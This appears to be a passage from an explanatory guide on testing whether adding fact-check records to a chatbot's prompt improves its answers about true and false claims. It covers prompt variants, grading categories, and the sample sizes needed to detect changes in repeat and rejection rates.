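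In one study, 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true and half false. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines. Another group also saw fact checks by ChatGPT 3.5, a third could choose whether to see them, and a fourth saw fact checks written by a person.

ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. It did badly on the true ones, confirming three, calling four false and expressing uncertainty about 13. For the participants who had to read its answers, the effects on belief were:

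| Headline | ChatGPT's answer | Change in the share who believed it |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | Down 12.75 percentage points |
| False | Unsure | Up 9.12 percentage points |

The study measured "discernment", the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones. ChatGPT's fact checks did not significantly change it, even though they were right about 90% of the false headlines. The human fact checks raised it by 18 points, mostly because people believed more of the true headlines.

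The experiment gives stronger evidence that these harms can happen than of how large they are. The first row of the table is based on four headlines and the second on only two, so one unusual headline could have changed either result a lot. The comparison with human fact checks also isn't quite fair to AI. A researcher wrote the human ones, each began with a clear and correct verdict, and the team collected that group's answers a year later. An AI fact check that was always correct and equally clear might have helped just as much. DeVerna told PsyPost that the version of ChatGPT in the study was outdated and that other models might give different results.

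In another, smaller experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 online workers to check claims using a language model's explanations or a search engine. The explanations helped, except when they were convincingly wrong.

A developer should count how often the chatbot repeats false claims, how often it rejects true ones, and how often it expresses uncertainty. If adding fact-check records halves the number of false claims it repeats but makes it cast doubt on many true ones, readers may be no better informed.

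### Four versions of the prompt

A developer can find out what a fact-check record adds by asking the model the same question with different records in the prompt and keeping everything else the same.

| Version | Question | Record in the prompt | Good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | How long should I boil tap water to get the lead out? | None | Boiling doesn't remove lead |
| Correct record | The same | Fact Desk on boiling and lead: False | The same correction, with a link to Fact Desk |
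| Irrelevant record | The same | A fact check on boiling and bacteria: True | The same correction, without using the verdict on bacteria |
| Expired record | Does David Dewhurst owe vendors more than $1 million? | PolitiFact, 2014: Mostly True | He did in 2014, but the record doesn't settle whether he still does |

The irrelevant record should be one that the matching software might return by mistake. Almost any model will ignore a football result when answering a question about lead, but a True verdict on a different claim about boiling water is much more dangerous because the model may apply it to the wrong claim.

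Testing with an expired record requires separate questions, about claims whose verdict was once right but no longer is. The developer should also ask these questions without a record, to see whether the old verdict makes the model's answers worse.

Comparing the versions shows how much a right match helps and how much a wrong one hurts. The developer can then combine these effects with the matching software's error rates. In an earlier example, the software returned 450 right records and 285 wrong ones for 10,000 questions. Suppose a right record improves 30 answers in every 100 and a wrong one spoils 20 in every 100. The records would improve 135 answers and spoil 57, a net gain of 78. A test with only correct records would not have shown the 57 spoiled answers. The PolitiFact retrieval experiment mostly left out this kind of harm, because the right summary was nearly always in the prompt.

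If the finished chatbot will search the web, it should also do so in every version of the test. Otherwise the developer won't learn whether the fact-check records improve on what the chatbot would find online anyway.

The questions also shouldn't copy the records' wording. In their study of chatbots' sources, Vykopal and colleagues had a language model paraphrase 100 claims, then corrected the wording by hand. The paraphrasing was meant to make a search less likely to lead straight to the original fact check. They also asked about each claim in two roles, as a fact-checker and as someone who believed it.

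Leading questions should make up a large share of the test, because many models handle them badly. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports a test of chatbots on multiple-choice questions about the day's BBC news. On ordinary questions about the United States and Canada, the four leading models were right 88–96% of the time. When the researchers changed one detail so that a question contained a false assumption, accuracy fell to between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4).

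Models that identified a false assumption didn't always answer the question correctly. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false assumptions but gave the right final answer to only 55% of the questions. Grok 4 pointed out 59% but did better overall, because its searches often found the correct facts anyway. Developers should record both results, since a chatbot that points out a false assumption can still mislead people if it then answers as if the assumption were true. The questions should also be open-ended, because accuracy in the same study dropped by 16–17% when the models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

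### True claims and recent claims

At least half the test questions should contain no false claim. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a test with only false claims can be. Its 25,000 claims come from fact-checkers' records, and half are sound while the other half are false or misleading. Models score each claim from −1 (false or misleading) to +1 (sound), and their error is the average squared distance from the correct score, so a model that is completely certain and wrong about every claim has an error of 4.

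| Model, without web search | Error on false or misleading claims | Error on sound claims | Error on all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.05 | 1.21 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

If the test had included only false and misleading claims, Gemini would have looked almost perfect and far better than Claude. It did worse overall because it also rejected many sound claims. With web search, Claude's error fell to 0.18 and was about the same for sound claims as for false and misleading ones.

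Rothermel and colleagues estimate that only about 0.3% of ClaimReview records yield a sound claim. This is well below the 4.3% that Guo and colleagues rated True, probably because Rothermel's standard also requires that any images be in context and that no important background be missing. Because sound claims were so rare, Rothermel's team had language models correct false claims using the explanation in each fact-check article. The team then discarded 23% of the corrected versions for problems such as being too specific for anyone to want to share.

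The corrections shouldn't share a recognisable style, such as always containing "not". For example, "Lead stays behind when tap water boils" is better than "Boiling tap water does not remove lead". Rothermel and colleagues found no sign that models had an advantage on their corrected claims, but warn that a model trained on such data might learn to exploit the style.

The claims should also be newer than the model's training data. When Rothermel and colleagues tested models without web search, the average error rose from about 0.6 for older claims to more than 0.8 for claims made after training ended. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7. Old claims therefore make the version without a record look better than it would on new ones, and the developer may conclude that records add little. Rothermel and colleagues add 1,000 claims to their set every three months and recommend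 the latest batch for most tests.

Research by Morgan Wack and others, cited by NPR, found that models may do much better on questions about false claims once their training data includes fact-checking articles. A model could therefore stop needing a fact-check record for a claim after its next update.

### Scoring the answers

NPR's three questions are a good basis for grading, with one addition for true claims. The graders shouldn't know which version of the prompt produced an answer, so the developer should remove links and publishers' names from the answers before the graders judge whether they are correct. At least two people should grade the same sample, to check that they apply the rules consistently.

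| The claim in the question | Chatbot accepts it | Chatbot rejects it | Chatbot gives no clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Repeated falsehood | Correct | Abstention on a false claim |
| True | Correct | Wrong rejection | Abstention on a true claim |

The results should include all six numbers. A single "failure rate" would hide the difference between NewsGuard's audits of August 2024 and August 2025, when chatbots stopped abstaining and both repeated and debunked more claims. An abstention such as "There's no reliable information about this yet" is the best answer when nobody has yet established the facts, but a poor one when the correct record is in the prompt.

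The sources need a separate check, because a link doesn't prove that the page supports the answer. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split Google's AI summaries into 98,020 statements and compared them with the pages they cited. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the statements, and the text the researchers' software could retrieve didn't address another 7%. A source's reliability had little relation to how accurately Google summarised it. A chatbot could likewise cite a good fact check and misreport its verdict.

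Software can do some of the grading. Rothermel and colleagues had four language models read each fact-check article and rate the claim, then averaged the ratings. The average agreed with human judges on whether a claim was sound, unsound or uncertain for 97.5% of 204 claims. Judging a chatbot's answer is a different task because the answer may hedge or contradict itself. People should therefore still grade a few hundred answers and compare their grades with the software's.

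The developer should test the product people will use, with the same settings, and record the model's version and the date of the test. Google's and OpenAI's objections to Full Fact's trial would not apply to such a test.

### How many questions a test needs

Most public audits are too small to detect a moderate improvement in one chatbot. If p is the repeat rate and n the number of prompts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

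margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a repeat rate of 30% on NewsGuard's 30 prompts, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) = 0.16, or about 16 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 46%.

In August 2025, Claude had the lowest repeat rate, 10%, followed by Gemini with 16.67%, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. With 30 prompts each, Claude gave three wrong answers and Gemini gave five, a difference that could easily be luck. In a year, Perplexity went from debunking every claim to repeating almost half, which is too large a change to be luck alone, although the claims had also changed.

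Comparing two versions of a chatbot takes more prompts than measuring one. If p₁ and p₂ are the repeat rates before and after the change, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 gives the test at most a 5% risk of mistaking luck for a real change, and the 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a change of this size. For a fall from 30% to 20%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 290 prompts for each version.

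| Change in the rate | Prompts for each version |
|---|---|
| 30% to 10% | 59 |
| 30% to 20% | 290 |
| 30% to 25% | 1,250 |
| 10% to 5% | 430 |

The last row also applies to a rise from 5% to 10%, so a developer needs about 430 true claims to detect that a chatbot has started wrongly rejecting 10% of them instead of 5%. With the mix of questions in Wang and colleagues' sample, an increase of that size would be enough to cancel the gain from Raza and colleagues' training experiment. A developer may therefore need to test more true claims than false ones.

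Asking both versions the same questions can reduce these numbers, because some questions are hard for any chatbot and the comparison no longer depends on which version got them. Suppose adding records corrects 12 of every 100 answers and makes two others wrong, so the repeat rate falls from 30% to 20%. About 110 questions, each put to both versions, would be enough. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the test would still need nearly 300.

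Several prompts about the same claim have the opposite effect. A chatbot that accepts a rumour in answer to a neutral question will probably accept it in answer to a leading one too, so the second answer adds less information. The number of prompts has to increase by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of prompts per claim and r is the correlation between answers about the same claim. With three prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2. NewsGuard's 30 prompts would then be worth only 15 independent ones, and the margin of error would be 23 points instead of 16.

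Averaging over many chatbots doesn't solve this either. In June 2025, 94 of the 330 answers in NewsGuard's audit repeated a falsehood, and in July about 66 did. Luck would be an unlikely explanation for the difference if the answers were independent, but each month's answers concern only ten claims, so two or three unusually convincing rumours could account for it. For the same money, a developer learns more from testing 300 claims with one prompt each than from testing 100 claims with three prompts each.

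Researchers could reasonably test the model on 300 false claims and 450 true ones, asking about each claim three times: with no fact-check record, with the correct record and with an irrelevant one. That would produce 2,250 answers, which would take one person 75 hours to grade at two minutes each. Testing expired records would take extra questions.

### Testing after launch

Once the chatbot is in use, the developer can run a fairer version of Full Fact's trial. The software randomly assigns each new record to be added to the chatbot's store either immediately or a week later. Three days after each record arrives, the developer asks the chatbot about its claim. Other news coverage and day-to-day variation affect both groups of claims equally, so any difference between them beyond chance comes from the records.

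The developer shouldn't delay records about urgent dangers, such as a false rumour about a flood barrier or a medicine, so the results won't cover those claims. Other records accumulate quickly. If a collection receives 800 suitable records a month and about three-quarters have a verdict of False, each group will have roughly 290 false claims after a month.
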